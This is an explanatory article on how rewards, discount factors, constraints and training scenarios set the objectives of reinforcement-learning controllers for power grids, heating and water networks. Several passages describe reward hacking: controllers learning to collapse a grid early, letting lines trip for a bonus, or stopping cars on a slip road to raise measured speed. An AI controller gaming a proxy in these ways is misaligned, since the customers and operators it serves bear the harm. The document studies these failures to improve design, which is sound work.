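# Objective specification in reinforcement-learning control of energy and critical infrastructure

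## How a learned controller for infrastructure gets its objective

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions comes to favour actions that score well. Researchers have tried this method on power grids, heating systems, water networks and road traffic, mostly in simulation. In each case, somebody has to choose how to score the results, as well as the limits, fixed rules and training situations. Together, these choices make up the controller's specification, which defines what it should achieve.

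Power grids are a convenient first case because RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network, has published a grid simulator and began holding public competitions on grid control in 2019.

### What a grid operator has to do

Electricity reaches customers through two layers of wires. The transmission grid carries it over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts, because high voltage reduces losses. Transformers then lower the voltage for the distribution grid, which serves homes at around 240 volts in Europe and 120 in North America.

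Transmission grid operators must meet three conditions at once, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains for newcomers. Every line must stay within its thermal limit, because current heats the metal, and a line that carries too much for too long sags towards the ground or damages the equipment around it. Voltage must stay within a safe range, and generation must match consumption.

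Electric power spreads over all the available lines according to physical laws, so nobody can send it from a particular power station to a particular town. When one line drops out, its share moves onto the others. If that overloads a second line, the second may drop out too, and a local fault can grow into a blackout.

The operator's cheapest remedy is topology control, which means switching a line on or off, or rearranging the connections inside a substation so that one junction becomes two and power takes different routes. This costs almost nothing, although Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) note in *RL2Grid* that engineers still debate how often the switches can move without wearing out the equipment. Redispatch means telling power stations to produce more or less than they had planned. Curtailment means ordering a solar or wind generator to produce less than it could. Both cost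 money, for fuel and for compensation to the owners. The most drastic remedy is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting supply to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Because these remedies affect different people, a controller that can choose among them also chooses who bears the burden.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the state is the condition of the system at one moment, including the flow on each line, the output of each generator, the consumption at each point, and the positions of the switches. An action is what the controller does next. The policy is the learned rule, today usually a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to what it does. After each step the controller receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from start to finish. In *RL2Grid*, a set of standard test problems, an episode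 covers a month in five-minute steps, or about 8,640 decisions.

The simulator is a program that models the grid and calculates the effects of each action. Training needs one because learning by trial and error on a live network would expose that network to the controller's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) gives this as the reason for building Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator.

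Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whoever sets $\gamma$ decides how much the controller will give up this afternoon to avoid trouble tomorrow. With five-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hour ahead counts for 89% of an immediate one, and a reward one day ahead counts for less than 6%. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the day-ahead figure is 75%.

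The reward formula includes only what someone put into it. Grid2Op, for example, represents a "load", typically a city or a large factory, by the power it draws. That figure doesn't show whether a district has many elderly residents or few.

### One five-minute step

Suppose one line on a small simulated grid is carrying 104% of its thermal limit. The policy receives an observation that includes this ratio for every line, the number of steps each line has been overloaded, and how the grid is currently connected. By default, the observation also includes current demand and generation, but not their future values. The policy then picks an action, such as moving two lines at one substation onto a second busbar (the metal bar that joins equipment there). Under the default rules in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, it may change one substation and one line per step.

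According to its developers, Grid2Op runs the rest of the step in a fixed order. It first loads the next five minutes of the scenario, which specify what every consumer will draw and what every producer would supply if the wires had unlimited capacity. It then adjusts the generators for any redispatch, curtailment or battery use the policy has ordered. If any generator cannot physically comply, the episode ends. Otherwise, a solver computes the flows and voltages across the whole grid, and the episode ends if it finds no solution.

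The simulator next imitates the grid's automatic protections. By default, a line disconnects after two steps above its limit, or immediately if the flow passes a higher threshold (twice the limit, in the developers' example). When a line disconnects, the simulator recalculates the flows without it. This may cause another line to disconnect, so the simulator repeats the process until no more do. A cascade can therefore happen within a single five-minute step. A line disconnected by the protections stays out for ten steps (fifty minutes) by default.

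If the grid does not fail, the simulator reads the new flows, updates its counters, computes the reward and gives the policy a new observation. Suppose the line that was overloaded is now at 93% of capacity. If the reward is for spare line capacity, the policy scores better than it would have by waiting, and training makes that kind of action slightly more likely.

The rule for ending an episode shapes the controller's objective more than it seems to. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that in the competitions, an episode ends as soon as any load or generator is disconnected, so losing one small town counts the same as losing the whole country. A controller trained under this rule cannot learn load shedding, because disconnecting a few customers to save the rest counts as total failure. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, version 1.11.0 added an optional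 feature that lets an episode continue after the controller disconnects a load or generator. With the feature on, the end of the episode no longer penalizes the loss of a customer, so the user has to define in the reward how bad that loss is and whether it is equally bad for every customer.

### The parts of a specification

A specification for a controller of this kind has six parts:

- The reward terms are the quantities that gain or lose points. *RL2Grid* uses time in operation, spare capacity on the lines, and the costs of redispatch and energy losses.
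- The weights set the exchange rate between those terms.
- The limits include thermal limits on lines and the speed at which a generator can change its output. A designer can build a limit into the simulator, state it as a constraint, or attach a penalty to breaching it.
- The fixed rules are instructions that people write by hand and that take over from the learned policy. *RL2Grid* has an optional rule that leaves the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its capacity.
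- The end-of-episode conditions define total failure.
- The training scenarios supply the demand, the weather and the equipment failures that the controller practises on.

A learned controller's objective depends on its training scenarios as well as its reward function, though an engineer looking for the objective would probably check only the file containing the reward. Grid2Op's *Environment* guide compares scenarios to the levels of a video game and shows users how to skip some and repeat others, for good reasons such as starting with easy cases. These choices change the objective because expected return is an average over the training scenarios. A kind of storm that never occurs in them has zero weight, whatever the reward formula contains.

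The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions show how much organisers can change by editing these parts. The first ran for six weeks from May 2019 on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, and contestants could change only the topology. Its score added up the spare capacity on all lines. The organisers argued in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) that spare capacity would reduce losses, slow the ageing of equipment and leave the grid more flexible. Spare capacity was thus a measurable proxy for these outcomes.

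In 2020 the grid grew to 36 substations, with planned maintenance and about 65,000 possible actions. A second contest that year added an opponent, a component of the simulator that disconnects lines without warning. A separate track of that contest used a grid of 118 substations and raised the renewable share from 10% to 30%. The 2021 round gave points for raising an alarm early enough before a failure, and more points for naming the right area. To prevent constant alarms, the organisers limited how much of the human operator's attention each controller could use. In 2022 they penalised the use of fossil fuels.

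The competition's organisers report in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) that a research team with no background in electricity produced a satisfactory controller. This reflects well on the simulator, but such a team depends on the specification to learn what a grid is for, and is unlikely to notice what the specification leaves out.

Real operators normally keep the grid in a condition where it would survive the failure of any single component, a standard that engineers call N-1. The basic competition rules do not require this, which is a well-known omission. The opponent's attacks push controllers toward the standard, but they affect only some lines at some moments, whereas N-1 covers every component all the time.

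### The older method, and what it makes visible

Grid engineers already had a way of stating objectives. It goes by the name of optimal power flow, and in its simplest form it reads:

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_i c_i(P_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |F_\ell|\le F_\ell^{\max},\quad V^{\min}\le V_n\le V^{\max}$$

Here $P_i$ is the output of generator $i$, $c_i$ is its cost, $F_\ell$ is the flow on line $\ell$, and $V_n$ is the voltage at point $n$. Further equations from physics relate the outputs, flows and voltages. Given the current demand, a solver finds the cheapest outputs that respect every limit, and repeats this when conditions change.

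Anyone who can read the formula can see which costs it trades off against each other. The limits are separate constraints, so no saving in fuel can justify an overload. Many solvers also report how much the total cost would fall if a given line could carry one more megawatt. A regulator who disagrees with a number can have it changed, and the next run will use the new value.

Van der Sar and colleagues explain that the problem becomes NP-hard once the solver may also rearrange substations, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently as the grid grows. A substation with seven connected elements has 55 possible rearrangements, according to *RL2Grid*, and a single substation on the larger test grids can have more than 65,000. Existing methods make the problem easier by covering only a few substations, simplifying the physics, or treating one moment in isolation, but many are still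 slow.

Reinforcement learning does the computationally heavy search during training, which may take days, so the finished network can then compute an action almost at once. Training also fixes the trade-offs, and afterwards nobody can read them off a formula. For example, an engineer using optimal power flow can work out from the stated costs and limits how much wind power will be curtailed to bring a line from 97% of its limit down to 94%. To find this out for a learned policy, the engineer has to run it on many cases and observe the results.

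The reward formula can be read directly, but the controller's behaviour also depends on the discount factor, the scenarios and how well the training went. Marchesini and colleagues trained some controllers with an explicit constraint on overloads and others without one. The constrained controllers overloaded the lines more severely, although a reader who had seen only the two specifications would have predicted the opposite. The researchers suspect that the constraint made the task too hard to learn. Correcting a weight in the reward formula is also slow, because it means training again and then checking what else has changed.

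In practice the two approaches overlap. The team that won both tracks of the second 2020 contest used a neural network to shortlist actions, then chose among them by a rule that a person can read, based on a separate measure of risk on the lines. In 2022 the second-placed team used a brute-force search after finding that reinforcement learning did no better, and the third-placed entry involved no learning at all. A readable formula can also leave out things that matter. An optimal power flow that minimises fuel cost no more accounts for elderly residents than a reward does, though the omission is easier to see.

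### How far use has come by late 2026

Research on learned control of transmission grids is still done in simulation. Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz, call more realistic simulators a necessary step before deployment. Real networks can have thousands of connection points, and the simulator, Grid2Op, uses synthetic data. It also lets an overloaded line heat up and disconnect, whereas human operators would do everything they could to prevent the overheating. On test grids of 36 and 118 substations, none of the standard algorithms they report on kept the grid running for a third of a simulated month on average, with or without hand-written rules to help. On the 14-substation grid, the best combination managed 99%. The researchers capped the computing time, and competition winners use far more elaborate designs,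 so these figures are a lower bound on what the field can achieve.

Other projects aim to advise people and leave control to them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing tools that could help American operators decide, for example, which areas to disconnect during a wildfire, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. One of the laboratory's engineers says the purpose is to augment "human oversight".

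Much of what the trade press calls AI for the grid neither controls the grid nor advises on its control. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* describes a three-year project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, with $14.2 million from the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. The aim is a model that can run a billion simulations a day of new demand joining the grid. Brookhaven's chief AI scientist for innovation claims speed-ups of up to a thousandfold in R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, while the official in charge of the Genesis Mission speaks of a factor of 100 in POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. Both men are promoting the programme. Such a model predicts what the grid will do and has no reward to maximise. The same is true of the forecasting partnership between the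 utility Santee Cooper and Google, described in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Planners may one day train controllers inside such fast models, and would then have to specify objectives for them.

Closed-loop control, where software acts on equipment without waiting for a person, is still a goal in some sectors but is already sold in others. Larson (2026) reports in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that Microsoft's $60 million partnership with the Department of Energy includes work on automating the control of nuclear reactors at national laboratories. Commercial and industrial buildings are further along. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes applications that adjust heating and cooling automatically or shift electricity use to cheaper hours, both of which have begun to enter service in recent years. Because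 "AI" covers many techniques besides reinforcement learning, this is stronger evidence that buildings use automatic control than that they use learned policies.

RAND's researchers estimated the benefits by modelling one very cold week in Europe. In the model, heating and cooling control more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Shifting demand also improved reserves but had little effect on prices. The researchers warned that such a system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's overall performance, and that it might act erratically in a type of natural disaster its training data barely covered.

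## What the reward measures and how its terms are weighted

A grid operator aims to keep the lights on at a reasonable cost. One competition controller, listed as D3QN-2022 in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, was rewarded only for keeping the lights on. It received 1 for every step the grid survived and 0 when the grid failed. With this reward, a good action and a bad one both earn 1 until the grid collapses, which may come hours after the mistake, so training has to go through many failures before the controller links the mistake to the collapse. Most designers therefore reward something they can measure at every step, such as how heavily the lines are loaded, and treat collapse separately.

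That measurable quantity is a proxy, and the choice of proxy is often poorly documented. Van der Sar and colleagues had to recover some teams' formulas from code. For one entry, the reward described in the slides differed from the one in the code.

### What the common grid rewards measure

The 2019 competition introduced the margin reward, which many later controllers reused. Write $\rho_\ell$ for the loading of line $\ell$, meaning its flow as a share of its thermal limit. Then:

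$$R_{\text{margins}}=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\min(\rho_\ell,1)^2\right)$$

An empty line scores 1, a line at half its capacity scores 0.75, and a line at or above capacity scores 0. Because the score falls with the square of the load, relieving a busy line raises it more than relieving a quiet one by the same amount. Bringing a line from 90% down to 80% adds 0.17, while going from 20% to 10% adds only 0.03.

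People often misdescribe this reward as the sum of squared margins, $\sum(1-\rho_\ell)^2$. A comment in Grid2Op's source code gives that formula, a few lines above the code that computes the actual reward. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) also gives the squared-margin formula, but it names Grid2Op's ready-made reward as the one used, so its controllers presumably trained on what the code computes.

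The formulas in the code and the comment can reward opposite behavior. For two equal lines, the code's formula gives 1.50 when both are loaded to 50% and 1.18 when one is at 90% and the other at 10%, while the comment's formula scores the same loadings 0.50 and 0.82. A reader of the comment alone would expect the controller to load one line heavily and leave the other nearly empty.

A second common reward looks only at the most heavily loaded line:

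$$R_{\rho}=\begin{cases}2-\rho_{\max} & \text{if } \rho_{\max}<0.95\\ 2-2\rho_{\max} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score drops from about 1.05 to 0.10 as the most heavily loaded line reaches 95%, which gives the controller a strong incentive to keep it below that level. The formula includes only that line, so if it is at 94%, forty others can rise from 50% to 90% without lowering the score.

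A third reward measures energy losses:

$$R_{\text{loss}}=\frac{\text{total consumption}}{\text{total generation}}-0.9$$

If 3% of the generated power is lost as heat in transmission, the reward is 0.07. Losses in a line grow with the square of its current, so this reward also discourages heavy loading. Van der Sar and colleagues report that it has performed well. But the reward weights each line by its electrical resistance, while the danger of an overload depends on how close the line is to its limit, so an overload on a short line with little resistance barely changes the reward.

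The exponential reward comes from a 2022 controller based on AlphaZero, a method originally developed for board games:

$$R_{\text{exp}}=e^{-u-0.5\,n_{\text{off}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{off}}$ is the number of disconnected lines. If no line is overloaded, $u$ is the amount by which the worst loading exceeds 50%, and reducing that loading below 50% does not improve the reward further. If any lines are overloaded, $u$ is the sum of their loadings, so two overloads score much worse than one.

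The following table shows the values of three of these rewards in the same situations. In the last column, the overloaded line has tripped (disconnected automatically) and the worst remaining line is at 93%.

| Reward | Worst line at 50% | At 93% | At 104% | After that line trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins (this line's share only) | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Maximum loading | 1.50 | 1.07 | −0.08 | 1.07 |
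| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The margin reward gives a disconnected line the full score because it carries no current, so the total reward can rise after a trip. Suppose the tripped line's flow moves in equal parts to four parallel lines of the same size, each previously at 20% loading. Each rises to 46%, and together they lose 0.69 points, but the tripped line gains 1, so the total rises by 0.31. The maximum-loading reward scores the trip as it would a solution to the problem. Only the exponential reward still reflects the loss of the line.

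In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues deal with this by giving disconnected lines a fixed penalty. The RL2Grid reward adds up three terms:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{survive}}+\beta R_{\text{overload}}+\eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The survival term rewards time in operation and lies between 0 and 1. The overload term runs from −1 to 1 and compares the flow on each line with its capacity. The cost term runs from −1 to 0 and covers redispatch and energy losses. It does not penalize topology changes, so for a controller that can only change the topology, it penalizes only energy losses.

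None of these formulas records which customers the controller's actions affect. Only the loss reward includes consumption, and it adds all customers' consumption together. One reason, as van der Sar and colleagues explain, is that the transmission operator's responsibility generally ends at the transformer that lowers the voltage. Under the default rules, any unserved load also ends the episode, so nobody needs to assign it a value (which the industry calls the value of lost load).

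According to Grid2Op's *Reward* guide, whoever builds a simulated grid also picks its default reward. Users can write their own, but they may well keep the default. The guide lists sixteen ready-made alternatives, such as LinesCapacityReward and EpisodeDurationReward, and none of their names refers to customers. In the competitions, contestants could change their training reward, but the organisers scored them by a fixed formula. The training reward was therefore a proxy for the score, which was itself a proxy for a reliable supply.

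Some teams avoid writing a reward by training the controller to copy an expert, a method called imitation learning. Eight of the 22 solutions that van der Sar and colleagues compare use it, and three of those do no reinforcement learning afterwards. The expert is a program that, in the earliest version, tries many actions in the simulator and picks the one that gives the lowest maximum loading, so a controller that copies it still learns to minimize the same proxy.

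### When collapse becomes the better course

A reward can also make failure attractive. Suppose a designer takes off one point for every step on which something is wrong, and the grid is under so much strain that something always is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from carrying on indefinitely is

$$-1-0.99-0.99^2-\cdots=-\frac{1}{1-0.99}=-100$$

If collapse incurs a one-off penalty of 50 points and ends the episode, the return is −50 for collapsing and −100 for carrying on, so training will favour collapse. With a penalty of 200, training will favour carrying on.

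The break-even penalty is the loss per step divided by $1-\gamma$, so it rises with the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is 10, and the penalty of 50 is ample. At $\gamma=0.999$ it is 1,000, and a penalty of 200 is too small. An engineer who raises $\gamma$ to give future rewards more weight could therefore cause a controller that had kept the grid running to bring it down, even though the reward is unchanged.

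With $\gamma=0.99$ and a penalty of 50, waiting $k$ steps and then collapsing gives a return of $-100+50\times0.99^k$. This is highest at $k=0$, so the best time to collapse is immediately. This changes only near the end of an episode, when 68 steps or fewer (a little under six hours) remain. The remaining discounted losses then total less than 50 points, so the controller would avoid collapse.

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) argue in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* that a reward should be positive at most steps and not too negative at the rest. Otherwise, the controller may learn to crash the system early to stop its losses from growing. They present this as a design rule and don't measure how often controllers learn to do this. Still, the arithmetic leaves little doubt about the incentive if the controller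 can find a way to cause a collapse, which is easy on a power grid.

Their own reward gives 0 for an invalid action and otherwise compares the cost of lost energy with the largest cost possible:

$$R=\frac{\text{MaxLoss}-\text{Loss}}{\text{MaxLoss}},\quad \text{MaxLoss}=M\cdot\text{generation},\quad \text{Loss}=M\,(\text{generation}-\text{consumption})$$

$M$, the marginal price of electricity, cancels, leaving consumption divided by generation. Losses therefore don't weigh more heavily when power is expensive. The price matters only when it is zero, because a separate rule then awards a full point.

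Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues use the earlier loss reward without subtracting 0.9. Omitting that constant makes keeping the grid running worth more relative to cutting losses. With 3% losses and $\gamma=0.99$, a steady grid is worth 97 points under their version and 7 under the older one, while permanently cutting losses by another percentage point is worth 1 point under both.

A controller might have to choose whether to risk immediate grid collapse to achieve this saving. Under the newer reward, which scores collapse at 0, taking the risk raises the expected return if the chance of collapse is below about 1%. Under the older reward, whose designers set the collapse penalty at 1, the threshold is 11%. Adding a constant to every step's reward would not change which policy is best if episodes could never end early. Because a collapse ends the episode, the constant affects how heavily the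 reward penalizes a blackout.

Most published grid rewards avoid favoring an early collapse by staying positive or by making the collapse penalty large. A 2020 controller listed as Binbinchen combined the maximum-loading reward with −300 for collapse and +500 for completing the episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, discounting reduces the completion bonus to 183 points when the end is 100 steps away, and to less than a millionth of a point at the start of a week-long episode.

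RL2Grid's weighted sum might score a controller higher for letting the grid collapse early than for keeping it running. On a strained grid with heavy redispatching, the overload and cost terms can both be negative and outweigh the survival term, and the formula has no separate term for collapse. The redispatching controllers that Marchesini and colleagues trained kept the grid running for at most a quarter of the month on each of the four grids they report. They don't attribute this to the reward, and continuous actions are hard to learn for other reasons. Adding a constant to every step's reward and training again would be an easy way to check whether the reward contributes.

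### Proxies that fail as controllers improve

In the early-crash case, anyone watching would notice the failure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a subtler problem, in which the measured reward goes up while the outcome it stands for gets worse. They used four simulators, covering road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. For each simulator they defined a "true" reward and one or more faulty proxies, with nine proxies in all. They trained controllers on the proxies and scored the controllers on the true reward.

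They sorted the faults into three types, which they explain with road traffic:

- Misweighting means having the right quantities in the wrong proportions. If a city cares about both journey times and emissions, a reward that barely penalises hard acceleration gives emissions too little weight.
- An ontological error means measuring a different quantity in place of the one intended, such as average speed in place of journey time.
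- A scope error means measuring over too small an area or too short a period. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

Grid rewards offer possible examples of ontological and scope misspecification. Using spare line capacity as a proxy for security of supply is an ontological choice, and a reward that leaves out effects beyond the transformer has a limited scope.

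Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, and in four of these the drop came abruptly as the neural network grew, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the single scope error. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they give some reason to consider what a reward measures before fine-tuning its weights. The count also depends on the test. One misweighted proxy in Riverraid was harmless as the network grew but lowered the true reward when training ran longer.

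The clearest case is traffic merging, where cars on a slip road have to join a highway. In the simulator, a standard model of human behaviour controls most of the cars, and the learned policy sets the acceleration of a few automated ones. The policy observes only the positions and speeds of the automated cars and of the cars just ahead of and behind them. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys and gentler acceleration. The proxy replaces journey time with average speed.

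Small networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the slip road and leave them there. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber the automated ones, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average speed rose and the controller's score improved. Average journey time also rose, because the people in the automated cars were stuck.

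Average speed and average journey time can both rise, as in this invented example. Suppose twenty cars each travel two kilometres at 20 metres per second, taking 100 seconds. If one car is stopped while the other nineteen travel at 24 metres per second, the average speed rises to 22.8. The nineteen arrive after 83 seconds, but if the stopped car takes ten minutes, the average journey lengthens to 109 seconds. This can happen because a car's speed can't fall below zero, which limits how much one stopped car can lower the average speed, while its journey time can grow without limit.

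But suppose the controller releases the car sooner, so that its journey takes five minutes. The average journey then takes 94 seconds, which is shorter than when everybody merged, even though that one car takes three times as long as it did then. Journey time is a better proxy than speed, but a reward based on its average would still score this outcome above letting everybody merge. Correcting the ontological error doesn't settle how much delay one person may bear for the sake of the rest.

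Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably catch bad proxies. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 simulated runs for each controller and found that harm occurred even where it was clearly positive. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. They also tested three automatic detectors that compare a suspect policy with a trusted one. In that merging case, the detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%, where guessing scores 50%.

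For two of the five harmful proxies, the judgment of harm depends on a debatable choice of true reward. In the COVID-19 simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. A public-health official might call this good policy, but it counts as a failure because the true reward also penalizes the political damage from acting before people see the danger.

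In the insulin case, the proxy was medical risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. The larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, but the larger network's treatment cost more than it saved. The proxy may be the right objective for a well-insured patient, who pays less of that cost.

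These experiments were all run in simulators, with faults the researchers planted, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in practice. The networks were also tiny by current standards. In the merging case, the trusted policy had a single hidden layer of four units.

### What a weight does

When a reward has several terms, the influence of each depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. A 2020 controller, listed as D3QN-2020 in van der Sar and colleagues' survey, used weights of 30 for operating costs, 200 for staying clear of overloads, 20 for keeping close to the standard layout and 3 for spare line capacity. The overload weight was ten times the layout weight, but overloads would have mattered ten times as much only if the two terms varied by similar amounts.

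A term's influence on the reward depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. For example, suppose a reward gives equal weights of 0.5 to the share of power delivered, which varies between 0.95 and 0.98, and to spare capacity, which varies between 0.2 and 0.8. The first term can change the total by 0.015 and the second by 0.3, so spare capacity has twenty times the influence. Designers therefore usually rescale the terms to a common range before weighting them, as RL2Grid does. The limits used for rescaling also affect each term's influence. If a designer divides costs by an imagined worst case that never happens, the cost term will hardly change.

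A weight is easier to judge when expressed as how much gain in one term offsets a loss in another. LJNAgent, a 2024 controller, added 4 points to the maximum-loading reward whenever the policy took no action. Suppose an action would reduce loading on the most heavily loaded line from 104% to 93%. That raises the score by 1.15 per step, so it takes four steps to make up for the lost bonus. If the policy did nothing, automatic protections would have disconnected the line by then under Grid2Op's default settings. The policy can therefore score higher by letting a line trip, unless this leads to collapse, which carries a 10-point penalty. The designers probably meant only to discourage needless switching.

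Marchesini and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each term and kept those that performed best. For controllers that move switches, these were 0.1 for survival, 0.3 for overloads and 0.3 for costs. For controllers that redispatch power stations, the cost weight rose to 0.6, so a euro counts twice as much. Survival has the smallest weight, even though it is the outcome by which they compare controllers. Choosing weights this way is sensible if the aim is to help an algorithm learn, but the weights are not a judgement about what money or reliability is worth.

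The best-performing discount factor in the same search was 0.9, the lowest value tested. At that value, a reward one hour ahead counts for 28% of an immediate one, and a reward one day ahead counts for practically nothing. Rewards more than a few hours ahead therefore have little influence on the agent's decisions, although its task is to keep a grid running for a month.

### Comfort against energy in buildings

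Heating makes the trade-off more tangible, since the controller has only two things to balance. A simple reward for a heating controller is

$$R=-(1-w)\,E-w\,D$$

where $E$ is the energy used in an hour, in kilowatt-hours, $D$ is the number of degrees by which the room falls short of 21°C, and $w$ is the weight on comfort.

Suppose keeping a well-insulated house one degree warmer takes 0.2 kilowatt-hours per hour, a draughty one takes 0.5, and $w$ is 0.25. In the insulated house, an extra degree subtracts 0.15 points for energy and adds 0.25 for comfort, so the controller heats to the full 21°C. In the draughty house, the same degree subtracts 0.375 points and still adds 0.25, so the best policy is to switch the heating off and let the room cool until some other limit applies.

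The reward uses the same formula and weight for both households, but when $w$ is between one sixth and one third, as here, the controller heats only the insulated house. This is the mechanism behind RAND researchers' worry that automatic control might divert energy from older and less efficient homes. Raising $w$ above one third would heat both houses fully, and lowering it below one sixth would heat neither.

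The abruptness comes from the shape of the discomfort term. If the term grows with the square of the shortfall, so that the third missing degree adds more to the penalty than the first, the same weight of 0.25 leaves the insulated house 0.3 degrees short and the draughty one 0.75 degrees short, and neither gets very cold. A designer who varied only $w$ would not discover this. Both versions also assume that 21°C suits everyone, which is doubtful for a household with a newborn or a frail grandparent.

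### Finding more than one compromise

Training with one set of weights produces a single policy, with one compromise among the reward terms. A different compromise requires different weights, and some compromises cannot be reached with any weights.

A weighted sum of objectives can fail to select a balanced policy whatever the weights. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets a weighted score of 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more. Choosing between the first two by coin toss would average 5 on each objective, but each run would still score 10 on one and 0 on the other.

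Multi-objective reinforcement learning delays combining the objectives and produces a range of policies to choose from. Lautenbacher and colleagues, who include staff of the grid operators 50Hertz and TenneT, applied it to topology control and believe they were the first to train a set of policies for this problem. One of their three rewards was for line loading. Another penalised departures from the default layout, measured by the number of substations where some equipment had moved to a different busbar. The third penalised frequent switching, which wears out equipment and makes work for operators.

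The method has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop trains one policy for given weights, estimating future rewards separately for each objective and combining them only when it updates the policy. The outer loop chooses the weights. It starts with the extremes, where a single objective has all the weight. It then finds the weights at which the best policy so far switches from one to another, and trains the next policy at the most promising of these points, because a better compromise is most likely there. Since the method still combines objectives by a weighted sum, it would also miss the even-handed policy in the example above.

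The resulting policies showed the trade-offs the researchers had expected. Better line loading sometimes required departing from the default layout, and some switching was necessary. A policy that switches rarely may also spend more time away from the default layout, because it leaves the grid in the last arrangement it set.

Lautenbacher and colleagues first compared their method of choosing weights with random choice. Their method scored 44.6 on hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of possible trade-offs the policies cover, and random choice scored 37.4. The standard deviations were about 30, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their method's policies were more evenly spread and closer to the best known trade-offs, but these were only the best that the two methods had found between them.

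They then compared multi-objective policies with a policy trained on line loading alone, measuring how much of a simulated week each kept the grid running:

| Test | Multi-objective | Line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| No unexpected failures | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two line failures a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four line failures a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| Half the training, no failures | 95.3% | 73.4% |

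Adding two objectives not directly related to survival made the grid survive longer, which is striking if taken at face value. The researchers' explanation is that a policy that switches less and stays near the default layout is more robust when a line drops out, and that it learns useful behavior earlier in training. This is plausible, since a fully connected grid withstands disturbances better.

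The comparison favours the multi-objective approach, though, because for each training run the researchers compared the longest-surviving policy from a whole set of multi-objective policies with a single policy trained on line loading. The best of several attempts will usually beat one attempt, even if the method is no better on average. The study used a grid with five substations and two test scenarios. Some of the figures also look like noise, since the multi-objective policies did better with two failures a day than with none, and the line-loading policy did better with four than with two. In the test without failures, the paper reports an improvement of 10.17 percentage points, but the two scores differ by 12.17.

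The practical benefit doesn't depend on those numbers. An operator who can look at ten finished policies and see how often each one switches is better placed than one who has to pick weights before seeing the results. But the operator can weigh only objectives that somebody has already written down, and all three here concern the grid's equipment and layout. Lautenbacher and colleagues suggest adding operating costs and environmental impact. Differences between customers would need a separate reward before any operator could weigh them.

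## Safety limits as penalties, constraints or fixed rules

A weighted reward lets a policy trade each term against the others. This suits switching costs and energy losses, but engineers usually intend a line's thermal limit to hold however large the saving from breaching it. A designer can express such a limit as a penalty, which subtracts from the reward for each breach, or as a constraint, which is stated separately so that training searches for the best policy that respects it. The designer can also have a hand-written rule or filter override the policy's action before it reaches the equipment.

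### Penalties put a price on the limit

Water networks are a useful example of a penalty because pumping has an obvious cost. *WaterAdmin* (2026), a paper on running community water networks, sets a minimum pressure so that customers get enough water and a maximum for safety. Its objective includes the energy cost $e_t\,E(x_t)$, where $E(x_t)$ is the electricity used for pumping decision $x_t$ and $e_t$ is the electricity price at time $t$.

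Suppose keeping the water pressure on a hilltop street above its minimum costs £2 of electricity an hour at night and £10 an hour in the early evening, and the reward subtracts £5 for each hour below the minimum. The best policy under this reward maintains the pressure at night, while residents are asleep, but lets it drop in the early evening, when they need water to cook. With a £12 penalty, the best policy would maintain the pressure at both times, unless the evening price of electricity rose by more than a fifth.

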